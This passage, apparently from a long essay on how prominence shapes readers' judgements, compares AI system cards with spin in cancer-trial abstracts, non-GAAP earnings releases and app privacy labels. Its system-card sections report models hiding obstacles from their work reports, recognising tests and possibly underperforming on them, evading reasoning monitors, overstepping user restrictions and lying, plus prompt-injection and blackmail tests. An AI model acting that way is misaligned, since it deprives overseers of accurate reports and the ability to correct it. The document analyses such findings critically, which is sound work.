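Page order does not explain why the prompt injection results got less attention than the blackmail test. On page 20, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had prevented 89% of prompt injection attacks with its safeguards on. To understand that figure, a reader has to know what prompt injection is, how hard the attacks were and whether 89% is good. Most readers already know what blackmail is, and a reporter can describe the test in one sentence. Fakier's highlights include both results and one from page 62, where Anthropic described conversations that drifted towards spiritual themes.

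The attention was somewhat unfair to Anthropic. No other developer had yet published a comparable alignment assessment, so readers had nothing to compare the result with. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous, when the main difference may have been that Anthropic had looked for dangerous behaviour. A shared test would have helped readers much more than a shared layout. Fakier favours a partly standard format, with minimum contents for everyone and room for details that differ between models.

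### How one finding travelled through the GPT-6.2 release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The company's tests had shown that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles from reports on its work. For example, a model might work around a missing file and not mention it.

OpenAI described this in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and again in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the card's opening overview point by point. Coverage included a story in The New Stack, a site for software developers, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

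| Place | Treatment of the unreported obstacles |
|---|---|
| Launch post | After the opening material on performance and price |
| Card, overview | Third point, in the second half of a sentence that begins with reassuring results |
| Card, body | A separate page, after at least 18 other entries in the contents list |
| The New Stack | The headline |
| IBTimes UK | No mention |

Readers who saw only OpenAI's overview got the mildest of three descriptions of the result. OpenAI wrote there that its models were more likely to "omit known obstacles", while The New Stack wrote in its headline that Astra was "twice as likely to hide coding failures". Unlike "omit", "hide" suggests intent, but the headline is closer to OpenAI's own name for the test, "Blocker Deception".

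The headline also did not specify what Astra was twice as likely as, as Owen (2026) pointed out in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, an explainer based on The New Stack's story. The headline gave no rate either. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 60% are both doublings, but a programmer who relies on the model would react to them very differently.

The New Stack's choice makes sense for its readers, who might use the model for coding the same day. The subject was also already in the news. In September, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1, partly because of how the model reported its own work to users, according to *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên's version of an AFP story. A reporter who remembered that would have known what to look for in November.

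OpenAI's headings also helped. "Blocker Deception" had been the 23rd entry in the contents list of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the company's October card for two other models. That is not a prominent place, but the stable heading let anyone who knew the name find the test in both cards within seconds.

### Two points in the same overview

The overview of the GPT-6.2 card also included the finding that Astra had shown more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz listed this fifth, two places below the unreported obstacles. He listed sixth that the new model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. IBTimes UK mentioned neither finding.

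For a reader judging the card, test awareness may matter more than the obstacles, because it casts doubt on every other score. But the finding is abstract and gives customers nothing obvious to do.

Mowshowitz treated it as one of the most important parts of the card and used it to interpret results elsewhere. OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight decline, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on them, deliberately or not. He calls this only his best fit to the data, and differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement. Still, a reader needs both the overview and the biology chapter to notice the question, and no order of headings would put the two side by side.

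Placing a claim first doesn't guarantee attention either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch post for the earlier model, began by calling it the world's most intelligent and aligned model. The Next Web (2026) reported that most of the attention went instead to a claim that the model amounted to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

OpenAI listed its evidence that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol third in its safety overview, which it published both in the card and as a separate page. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. According to Thanh Niên, however, a study published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 28 September found that GPT-6 Astra departed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of tests probably measured different behaviour,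 so both results could be right. But the favourable result was near the top of OpenAI's card, while the unfavourable one appeared weeks later in another organisation's document.

### Footnotes and test setups

Bad news can also be a detail that weakens good news. In the GPT-6.2 launch post, OpenAI wrote that Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) complained in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that footnotes in tiny type changed how the launch scores read.

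IBTimes UK left out the safety findings but explained the scores well. Its third paragraph says that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that involved a fallback model. That paragraph also gives both models' reasoning settings, and an earlier one mentions that the scores include partial credit.

With those numbers, a reader can check how much the exclusion matters. GeekPark puts Astra's best score at a little over 78. Even if Fable had earned full credit on all nine missing tasks, it would have trailed by about 3.5 points. The exclusion therefore changes the size of Astra's lead but not the order of the models, at least on this measure. IBTimes UK gave its readers enough information to work out whether the suspicion GeekPark encouraged was justified.

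GeekPark gave more space to users' impressions. Eight minutes after the launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable, and the business professor Ethan Mollick found it unstable and odd. Comments like these reach the public faster than anyone can read a system card. They can reveal problems that a developer's tests missed, but they aren't based on fixed tasks and include no record of how the model was set up.

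### Reviewers, staff and AI summaries

Few people will spend two hours reading a model card, so most rely on what someone else selects from it. Mowshowitz says he concentrates on what is new and important, and tries to skip results that look the way he expected. This is a good way to find bad news in a long document, but it is less useful for comparing developers, because ordinary results matter too. If two companies got the same unremarkable score on a test, a review of either card might leave it out, and readers would not learn that the companies were alike.

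An experienced reviewer can also notice what a system card leaves out. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's card for that model lacked much of what Anthropic normally includes, such as a full assessment of alignment or model welfare. He noticed the gap because he had read Anthropic's cards. A first-time reader would need a list of expected contents to notice it.

Mowshowitz concluded from evidence in the same card that the model overstepped users' restrictions and sometimes lied. He credits OpenAI's Micah Carroll with drawing attention to the model's misbehaviour in coding tasks. Staff who point out their own company's bad results can make them more prominent than a better heading would, but readers can't count on staff to do this every time.

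Reviewers also catch edits to published cards. According to Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 card first described AI self-improvement as coming, but OpenAI edited the passage on launch day to describe it as a possibility. Someone who first read the card that evening would have seen only the softer wording, unless the change log mentioned the edit.

AI summaries may soon matter more than any human reviewer, since anyone can give a 200-page card to a chatbot. It is still unclear what these summaries leave out. If a reader asks for the main points, the chatbot will probably produce something close to the developer's own overview, with the same emphasis. Readers could uncover findings from any page by asking specific questions, such as which safety results got worse since the last model.

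If people read cards this way, consistent terms will matter more and chapter order will matter less. A chatbot that searches three companies' cards for "evaluation awareness" could miss passages that use other names for it. Readers also have to know what to ask, and a reporting checklist would help them. A fluent answer may still be wrong. NVIDIA's card-writing tool, for example, filled in fields it had little information about.

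These cases show that a result on page 27 can become a headline, and that two neighbouring points in one overview can get very different amounts of attention. But because people noticed every finding traced here, we can't tell from these cases how often a worrying result on page 170 goes unmentioned. To find out, researchers would have to give readers the same report with the finding in different places and test what they noticed, much as others have done with medical abstracts and company earnings releases.

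## Experiments on prominence in medical abstracts and earnings releases

Medical researchers and public companies often have two results to report, one more flattering than the other. They may have to include both, but they usually choose which comes first. Researchers have tested how much the order sways expert readers, and American regulators have written a rule about it for company accounts.

### Spin in reports of cancer trials

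Investigators in a clinical trial normally choose a primary outcome in advance as the main measure of whether the treatment works. They also measure secondary outcomes and may compare subgroups of patients. Suppose a cancer drug fails to improve survival, the primary outcome, but patients under 60 report less pain. An abstract that ends by recommending the drug for pain relief in younger patients has "spin", even if every figure in it is correct.

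The favourable result may well be luck. If a useless drug is tested in 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one will look significant. Naming one outcome in advance guards against this, but only if readers can see how that outcome turned out.

Spin is common in reports of trials with disappointing results. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* cites a 2010 systematic study that found misleading conclusions in more than half of the reports it covered on trials with nonsignificant results. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 trials and finds spin in 48% of the abstracts' conclusions and 54% of the main-text conclusions, so readers of the full article may meet the same slant. These counts involve judgement because, as *Large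 Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* acknowledges, the line between a balanced summary and a misleading one isn't always clear.

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested how spin affects readers in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They took published abstracts of cancer trials that had a nonsignificant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion, and rewrote them without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. These clinicians had written up trials, run them or reviewed French grant applications, so they probably had more practice at reading trial reports than most doctors. The clinicians did not know what the study was testing.

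Each clinician answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | Yes |
| How rigorous was the trial? | 4.5 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Are you interested in the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | Yes |
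| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | No |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | No |

Spin raised the rating of the treatment by 0.71 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. That interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen clinician who had read the spin would rate the treatment higher than a randomly chosen clinician who hadn't about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. Most of the disagreement between clinicians was therefore not due to spin. On average, both groups rated the treatment well below the middle of the scale.

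On average, the clinicians who read abstracts with spin rated the trial's methods lower but the treatment higher. They may have sensed that something was missing without fully correcting for it, although the averages don't show whether the clinicians who rated the methods lower were the same ones who rated the treatment higher.

The trial does not isolate the effect of position. Spin included stressing favourable secondary results, describing the primary outcome incompletely, leaving out safety data and drawing a stronger conclusion, so the rewritten abstracts differed from the originals in completeness as well as prominence. Reordering the same sentences might have had a smaller effect.

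A later trial did not reproduce the result. Shinohara and colleagues (2017) gave Japanese clinicians abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion. Among the 567 clinicians in the analysis, the two groups' ratings of the treatment's benefit did not differ significantly. A trial of that size would have had about an 85% chance of detecting a true effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with just under 60% for Boutron and colleagues' trial of 300 clinicians. The effect of an overstated conclusion alone is therefore probably smaller than 0.71 points, at least among clinicians like those in Japan.

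Spin had a much larger effect on people without medical training. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories*, on which Boutron also worked, tested how patients and caregivers rated drugs after reading news stories about them. Spin raised the average rating by 1.7 points for stories about laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials in people and 2.3 for later trials, or about two-thirds to nine-tenths of a standard deviation. Expertise probably explains part of the difference from the clinicians, but news stories also give readers fewer figures for checking the conclusion.

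### The CONSORT checklist

Medicine's best-known remedy for poor reporting is CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials first published in 1996. It became a model for checklists in other fields, and STREAM follows the same approach for AI tests in biology and chemistry. One CONSORT item covers allocation concealment, which is how the investigators kept doctors from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. A doctor who knew could steer healthier patients towards the new drug.

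In a Cochrane review, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations of the CONSORT checklist's effect, covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Even those five may not all be due to the checklist, since the journals that endorse it may have been stricter to begin with.

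Authors still left a great deal out of trial reports ten years after CONSORT first appeared. Hopewell and colleagues (2010), in the medical journal BMJ, compared reports indexed in December 2000 with 616 from December 2006.

| Item | Reported in 2000 | Reported in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | 45% | 53% |
| How the investigators calculated the sample size | 27% | 45% |
| How they generated the random sequence | 21% | 34% |
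| Allocation concealment | 18% | 25% |

These figures cover all kinds of journals, so they understate how well the checklist worked where editors enforced it. But a journal can endorse a checklist with little effort, while checking every manuscript against it takes staff and time. STREAM could have the same problem if developers endorsed it and nobody checked their reports.

Full compliance with the checklist would not remove spin either, because an abstract can report the failed primary outcome in the middle and still end with the one subgroup that improved. It would make the spin easier to detect, though, because readers could find the primary outcome.

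Readers may also ignore an item after it is included. CONSORT recommends that abstracts name a trial's source of funding. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed general practitioners abstracts with and without funding or conflict-of-interest disclosures. They found no evidence that the disclosures had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions, though a smaller effect is possible. The information is still useful to the few readers who look for patterns across many trials, such as whether company-funded studies report more favourable results.

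### Official and adjusted earnings

Company accounts allow a cleaner test of position, because a company can publish the same two numbers in either order. American companies calculate their official earnings under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP). Many also publish adjusted earnings, called "non-GAAP" or "pro forma" earnings, which leave out items that managers consider unusual or unrelated to the main business.

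The Journal of Accountancy describes an imaginary firm, Champ Co., with $1 million in revenue, $600,000 in operating costs, a one-off gain of $300,000 and a one-off loss of $800,000.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official earnings | $1,000,000 − $600,000 + $300,000 − $800,000 | $100,000 loss |
| Adjusted, without either one-off item | $1,000,000 − $600,000 | $400,000 profit |
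| Adjusted, without the one-off loss | $1,000,000 − $600,000 + $300,000 | $700,000 profit |

The $400,000 may be the best guide to next year's earnings if the gain and the loss won't recur. The $700,000 is much harder to defend, because it includes the gain but leaves out the loss. Adjusted earnings can therefore inform or mislead investors, and so can putting those figures first.

In *Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases* (a 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2005), Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto studied where companies put their adjusted and GAAP earnings. They read 1,518 quarterly releases from 253 companies that had used adjusted earnings in early 2001. They gave each figure five points if it appeared in the headline, four for the first or second paragraph, three for a later paragraph, two if it appeared only in the financial statements at the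 end, and one if it was missing.

The adjusted earnings figure was in the headline of 20% of releases, and the official one in 9%. The official figure appeared only in the financial statements in 17% of releases, compared with 2% for the adjusted one. Companies gave a figure more prominence when it had risen from the same quarter a year earlier. They also stressed adjusted earnings more when the official figure showed a loss and the adjusted one a profit. The pattern held within single companies, whose managers moved the figures from quarter to quarter as results changed. If managers had simply put the more informative measure first, they would have had little reason to keep moving it.

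Bowen and colleagues also looked at share prices over the three days around each release. They ranked companies by their returns and by how much earnings had changed from the year before. Companies with the best change in earnings ranked about 17 percentiles higher on returns than those with the worst when the adjusted figure was in the third paragraph or lower, and 30 percentiles higher when it was in the headline or the first two paragraphs. The corresponding difference for official earnings was not statistically significant, though a test using the finer scale gave weak evidence of one.

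Prominence may not have caused the stronger reaction. Managers may give a figure more prominence when it contains real news, and investors would react to that news wherever it appeared. Bowen and colleagues present the share-price results as supplementary evidence, partly because they had to estimate what investors had expected.

### Elliott's experiment and its successors

An experiment can separate the effect of the order of the figures from the effect of the news in them. *Are Investors Influenced by Pro Forma Emphasis and Reconciliations in Earnings Announcements?* (Elliott, 2006) varied the emphasis on adjusted earnings and whether the release included a reconciliation, a table that shows how the company got from official to adjusted earnings. For Champ Co., the table would start with the official loss of $100,000, add back the $800,000 loss and subtract the $300,000 gain to reach adjusted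 earnings of $400,000.

Nonprofessional investors judged the company more favourably when it emphasised the adjusted figure, but merely including the figure did not sway them. They didn't seem to consider the emphasised figure more informative, so Elliott attributes the effect of emphasis to an unintended influence on their thinking. The reconciliation reduced that effect.

Professional analysts responded to the table in the opposite way. With a reconciliation, they considered the adjusted figure more reliable and relied on it more. This may be reasonable, since an analyst who can see that a company left out only a factory fire has good reason to trust the adjustment. But it doesn't fit the expectation that added detail makes experts more sceptical of a favourable number.

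Emphasis alone had little effect on the analysts. In *Does Pro Forma Reporting Bias Analyst Forecasts?* (2007), they rated earnings performance at an average of 31.94 on a 100-point scale when the release emphasised adjusted earnings and 28.82 when it gave only the official figure. But Bowen and colleagues cite an earlier version of Elliott's paper in which analysts' judgements did shift when a company reported an official loss and an adjusted profit.

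Trading data also point to a difference between amateurs and professionals. *Pro Forma Disclosure and Investor Sophistication* (Allee, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2007) used trade size to distinguish less sophisticated investors from more sophisticated ones. The less sophisticated investors relied more on adjusted earnings when these appeared before official earnings, while the order made no difference to the more sophisticated ones. Trade size is an imperfect guide to sophistication, since a large fund can split an order into small trades. But these investors were risking their own or their clients' money, unlike participants in an experiment.

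*Does Pro Forma Reporting Bias Analyst Forecasts?* reports an experiment in which 48 analysts forecast a company's earnings per share. Those who saw both the official earnings figure and the company's adjusted figure, which excluded some costs, made significantly higher forecasts than those who saw only the official one. Experienced analysts were no less affected than newer ones. The higher forecasts could have been reasonable if the excluded costs were unlikely to recur. The experiment tested the effect of including the adjusted figure and did not vary its position, but it suggests that professionals who ignore the order of two numbers may still respond to a number that the company chose to add.

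The strongest challenge to the idea that prominence misleads is *Disclosure Prominence and the Quality of Non-GAAP Earnings* (Chen, Gee and Neilson, 2021), which studied companies that reported adjusted earnings per share between 2003 and 2016. Companies that put the adjusted figure first generally had higher-quality adjusted figures. A minority used prominence to mislead, and investors tended to monitor these companies less closely. When the adjusted figure was of poor quality, investors ignored its prominence.

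*Relative Emphasis on Non-GAAP Earnings in Conference Calls* (2020) points weakly the other way. On calls with investors, managers emphasised adjusted earnings more when those earnings were higher than the official ones or met a target that the official ones had missed. They also did so when official earnings were a poor guide to the company's value. The study finds only "somewhat weak evidence" that managers did this mainly to impress. Readers therefore have reason to check a flattering figure that is put first, but its position doesn't prove that it is misleading.

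### The equal-prominence rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what public companies tell investors. Since 2003 it has required a company that uses an adjusted figure in a filing to present the comparable official figure "with equal or greater prominence" (rule reproduced in Deloitte's *Appendix F — Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*) and to reconcile the two figures. The prominence requirement also applies to quarterly earnings releases that companies furnish to the SEC.

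For years the requirement had limited effect. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it attracted little debate when the SEC proposed it, and SEC staff at first published little guidance on it. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the software company Intuit moved its adjusted earnings higher up in its releases after the new rules took effect. Chen and colleagues found that a large proportion of companies with adjusted figures put them first despite the rule.

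One difficulty is that two figures can't both come first, so "equal" prominence is hard to define. In May 2016 the SEC's staff published specific examples of what they would object to. The current version, in the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), which the staff updated in December 2022, treats an adjusted figure as too prominent if, for example, the company:

- puts it before the official figure, including in a headline
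- prints it in bold or larger type
- calls it "exceptional" without an equally prominent description of the official figure
- gives it a chart or a discussion that the official figure lacks

This list covers position, typography, wording and the space given to each figure, so it is about as close as any regulator has come to defining prominence. It is stricter than the rule, which does not require the official figure to go first. An article on JD Supra, a legal analysis site, questions whether a company that departs from the staff's reading has broken the law, since the SEC says such interpretations are not rules.

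Companies responded quickly anyway. Audit Analytics' *A Look at Non-GAAP Reporting after New SEC Guidance* found that the number of S&P 500 companies putting an adjusted figure before the comparable official one in their headline fell from 202 (40%) before the guidance to 28 (6%) after it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Early Returns* (2016) reports a survey of 100 earnings releases by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, in which 79 companies had changed how they presented adjusted measures since the previous period. Those changes include some unrelated to prominence, such as more detailed reconciliations.

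There was no control group, but the fall from 202 companies to 28 right after the guidance is hard to explain without it. Over the following months, the SEC also sent companies more than 30 letters about their adjusted figures, so the examples came with a visible threat of enforcement.

Public pressure had produced a similar shift earlier, without a rule requiring it. Bowen and colleagues compared earnings releases from 2001 with those from 2002, which followed the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron and an SEC warning about adjusted earnings.

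| Share of releases | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted figure mentioned first | 81% | 49% |
| Official figure mentioned first | 19% | 51% |
| Adjusted figure in the headline | 24% | 15% |
| Official figure in the headline | 7% | 12% |

Some of this shift would have happened without any scandal. Bowen and colleagues chose companies that were already using adjusted earnings in early 2001, so the number using them could only fall, and some companies were bound to stop over time. The later examples of Intuit and the 202 companies suggest that the effect of the scandals wore off.

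The 2016 guidance changed the order of the figures much more than the figures themselves. A year later, 95% of S&P 500 companies still published an adjusted measure, according to Audit Analytics. The consultancy Cornerstone Research notes that problems other than prominence improved less, partly because companies and officials have to use judgement to identify them. For example, deciding whether a cost is unusual takes knowledge of the business, but checking which number comes first in a headline does not.

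*A Decade Later* (Ashby, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) followed adjusted earnings per share up to 2023 and measured how well the items that companies excluded predicted later performance. A one-off cost should predict nothing, so a strong link suggests that companies are leaving out ordinary costs. The link weakened after the SEC's letters but soon returned to nearly its 2016 level, and over the latest decade it was more than twice as strong as in 2003 to 2012. Among managers' adjusted figures, 88.6% excluded some recurring item. In a hand-checked sample, more than a third of the releases excluded something too unusual to fit a common category, which makes adjusted earnings hard to compare across companies.

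Ashby and colleagues did not test whether the prominence guidance caused any of this, and they still consider adjusted earnings informative. But companies could clearly comply with a rule about order while making the second number more flattering. If Chen and colleagues are right, the guidance may also have had a drawback, because companies with good adjusted figures could no longer signal that the figures were good by putting them first.

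### Applying the findings to AI safety reports

The overview of a system card is the part most like an abstract or an earnings release, because it is short, the developer writes it, and many people read nothing else. The medical and accounting studies suggest that its emphasis could shift readers' judgements somewhat, and that it would affect customers and journalists more than specialists.

AI specialists may be less protected than financial analysts from the effects of prominence. Analysts know that every earnings release must contain an official figure, and they can go straight to it. A system card has dozens of safety results, none of them official. It also covers several fields, so an expert on cyberattacks may read the biology chapter as a non-expert.

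Spin is also harder to identify in a system card. In a trial, other researchers can check the conclusion against a primary outcome the investigators chose beforehand. Developers seldom name one main safety test in advance, so critics usually can't show that they stressed a secondary result after the main one failed. A critic can object that OpenAI put reassuring results ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's unreported obstacles, but can't point to a prior plan to show which result mattered more.

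Placement probably matters more in system cards than these experiments suggest, because a typical card is far longer than a medical abstract, which has a few hundred words. Participants in the experiments could read everything, so the studies mostly measured how much weight people gave to information in front of them. A reader of a long card may never reach a finding on page 170 unless a search or an AI summary leads them there.

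Readers also differ in how much reason they have to read carefully. The clinicians in the spin trial were not treating anyone, and might have read more carefully before prescribing a drug. Investors lose money when they misjudge a company, which may help explain why the more sophisticated ones ignored placement. An official deciding whether a model is safe has strong reasons to read closely, while a customer choosing a chatbot has fewer. Neither is likely to get feedback as clear as the share price gives investors.

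People who read many reports from the same companies may learn to discount the emphasis. Investors see four earnings releases a year from each company, and Chen and colleagues found that they ignored prominence when the figures were poor, which fits this explanation. Regular reviewers of system cards also learn what each developer tends to put first. But developers keep changing their tests and layouts, so reviewers can rely less on their experience with old cards than investors can on their experience with last quarter's release.

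An equal-prominence rule would be easiest to apply where a safety result has an obvious counterpart. A developer that highlights a model's score with safeguards on could have to put the score without them beside it, in the same type. Likewise, a developer that highlights an improvement on one version of a test could have to give equal prominence to a decline on another. For most findings, someone would first have to decide what the counterpart was, whereas the SEC could use accounting standards to decide this.

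The missing experiment on system cards could be small if placement mainly affects whether readers notice a finding. If 60% of readers noticed it on page 2 and 30% on page 170, researchers would need about 40 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 250 for each version if placement only changed how safe readers think the model is, and by as little as spin changed the clinicians' ratings.

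## Standard labels for privacy, loans and food

Unlike doctors and investors, most people who install an app, take out a mortgage or buy a ready meal are not used to dense documents, so companies and regulators have designed short standard forms for them. Researchers have tested these forms on thousands of people, and their results distinguish three effects: whether readers find a fact, whether they choose differently because of it, and whether companies change what they do.

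### Finding facts in a privacy policy

*Designing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, 2012) quotes an estimate that a typical internet user would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the sites they visit. In 2009, Kelley and colleagues used five focus groups to help design a "nutrition label" for privacy. The label is a table with a row for each type of information, such as location, and a column for each use or recipient, such as telemarketing. Readers can find the same fact in the same place on every label, and companies can't use vague wording because every cell holds one of four standard symbols.

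In 2010 they gave each of 764 people online one of five formats and measured how quickly and accurately participants found facts and compared companies. Three formats were standard: the full label, a shorter label and a short text in fixed terms. The other two were companies' ordinary policies and layered policies, which put a summary on top of the full text. Participants were faster and more accurate with the standard formats, and enjoyed them more.

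The short text had no table, so the table can't be the only reason for the improvement. Kelley credits the structure, the fixed and defined terms, and the explicit entries for data that a company does not collect. An ordinary policy may not mention such data, so the reader has to guess whether the company collects it.

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, an earlier experiment with 749 internet users, was less encouraging. It compared six companies' ordinary policies with a standard bulleted report and with layered policies. People answered questions about the policies faster with the two standardised formats, but less accurately with the layered one, and no format let them understand the companies' practices reliably. Some readers of the layered policies may have stopped at the summary when the answer was in the full text. The layers that Chmielinski and colleagues suggest for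 AI documentation could have the same problem.

Others doubt that short formats can do much. A guide for online businesses by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, lists summary tables among techniques with mixed evidence, along with shorter terms and simpler language (BIT, 2019). Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* argues that no label or icon has satisfactorily replaced a full description. A label works best for the questions its designers foresaw, and a regulator looking into an unusual practice will still need the full description.

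### Choosing between apps

Kelley also tested whether a label changes what people choose. In an online study, about 250 people chose between two Android apps in each of six categories. One app in each pair asked for fewer permissions to access the phone's data and functions. Some participants saw Android's usual permissions screen, which was separate from the app's main page. Others saw a "Privacy Facts" checklist on the main page, between the description and the reviews.

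| Type of app | Chose the app with fewer permissions: usual screen | Chose the app with fewer permissions: checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter reader | 26% | 52% |
| Word game | 40% | 61% |
| Calorie tracker | 57% | 73% |
| Streaming music | 18% | 28% |
| Flight tracker | 39% | 36% |
| Document scanner | 72% | 61% |

On average, the checklist raised the share from 42% to 52%. If each version had about 125 participants, chance could explain gaps of up to roughly 12 points, so only the first three differences are clear. The checklist had less effect where the apps differed in other ways. One of the music apps had a well-known brand and 50 million downloads, and the flight trackers had different star ratings. Kelley concludes that privacy information influences choices most when the options are otherwise similar.

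The checklist changed the wording and position of the information, and position probably mattered a lot. In a smaller laboratory version, four of the ten people given the usual screen never opened it, and the others spent about three seconds on it. But all the participants were playing a role, and none had to keep the app they picked.

*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research from real app stores in which demand for apps fell when their labels disclosed sensitive data. That gives developers a reason to improve their practices, but also a reason to leave things off the label.

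### How accurate the app-store labels are

Apple began requiring privacy labels similar in style to Kelley's in late 2020, and Google added a "Data Safety" section to its store in 2022. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) points out that developers fill in Apple's form by hand and that nothing ties their answers to the app's code. Two apps' labels can therefore be very easy to compare and still lead the reader to choose the less private app.

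*Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared Apple's privacy labels with what the apps did. Developers of 22.2% of the apps claimed to collect no data. Of those apps, 80.2% contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code for following users, and 68.6% sent data to a known tracking domain the first time they ran. The 68.6% figure is stronger evidence, since an app can contain code that it never uses.

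Even so, the labels were somewhat informative. About 69% of apps with a "no data" label contacted a tracking domain at the first start, compared with 91.4% of apps whose developers admitted collecting data. Most "no data" labels were still false, so a shopper who took one literally would usually have been misled. *Lalaine* (2022), which checked the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps against their data flows, warns that false labels can steer the people who care most about privacy towards apps that collect a lot.

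Google's labels have similar problems. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study by Arkalakis and colleagues, who observed nearly 5,000 Android apps in use and found that 81% misrepresented their data practices in the Data Safety section. It also cites Khandelwal and colleagues, who compared the labels of more than 100,000 apps listed in both Google's and Apple's stores and found that 60% reported different practices in each. Some of those developers may have reported honestly in both stores, because Apple and Google divide data into different categories.

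Other researchers compared labels with privacy policies, which is easier than watching what the apps do but gives weaker evidence, because the policy may be wrong too. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) found that Google's labels and the policies agreed on about two-thirds of the entries on data collection, yet more than 90% of apps had at least one mismatch. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Google's form has 14 categories. A label with an independent 85% chance of matching the policy on each one would still have a 90% chance of at least one mismatch.

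*Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 apps and classified 13% of the labels as under-reporting. But it counted any label listing no more than one data type, including the label of Signal, a messaging app known for privacy that may really collect very little. The paper has better evidence of under-reporting in its finding that 37% of the developers claimed to share no data with third parties although their own policies indicated that they did. It also found over-reporting in 11% of labels, including Instagram's, where the developer had ticked every type of data. Like boilerplate, ticking everything protects the company and gives the reader nothing to compare.

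Many of the errors seem honest. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), one developer explained that they had declared no data collection because their app collected only anonymous analytics through a Google service. Another had left a box unticked and never finished the form. The study also found signs that Google was not checking the answers thoroughly.

The problem persists in newer apps. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset and found 1,127 cases in which an app collected a type of data that its developer had left off the label, most often diagnostics, usage information or device identifiers. These omissions made up 63.1% of the violations, and in the other 660 or so, the developer had explicitly denied collecting the data. The researchers suspect that developers often don't know what third-party code in their apps collects.

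Readers tend to base their judgments on what the form discloses. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (2025) asked 190 people to judge an app's practices, first from its description and then after using the store's privacy information. Their answers depended on how much the developer had disclosed only after they had used that information. A label should have this effect when it is accurate, but an inaccurate one makes readers more confident of something false.

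AI developers' forms can contain the same errors, whether people fill them in or software does, as with NVIDIA's tool. They are also harder to check than an app's privacy label, because outsiders can't inspect a company's training data the way they can run an app and watch what it sends.

On the third effect, there is better evidence that developers under-report the data they collect than that they collect less of it. *Honesty is the Best Policy* cites studies which found that very few developers made a privacy label before they had to, and that those who had to add one when they updated their app probably left out some of the data they collected.

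### Mortgage forms

*Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007), a study for the US Federal Trade Commission, used accurate mortgage forms for invented loans, so any mistake was due to the form or the reader.

The study had 819 participants in 12 places. All had recently taken out a mortgage, about half of them from subprime lenders, which lend to riskier borrowers. Each person received forms for two loans and answered questions such as which loan cost less and how much cash the borrower would owe at closing. Half used the existing federal forms, with some extra details that many lenders add. The other half used a three-page prototype with the key costs on the first page and the details on the next two.

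People answered 61% of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80% with the prototype. The table shows the share of people who got particular costs wrong. APR, the annual percentage rate, combines interest and other finance charges.

| Cost | On the existing forms? | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Yes | 51% | 13% |
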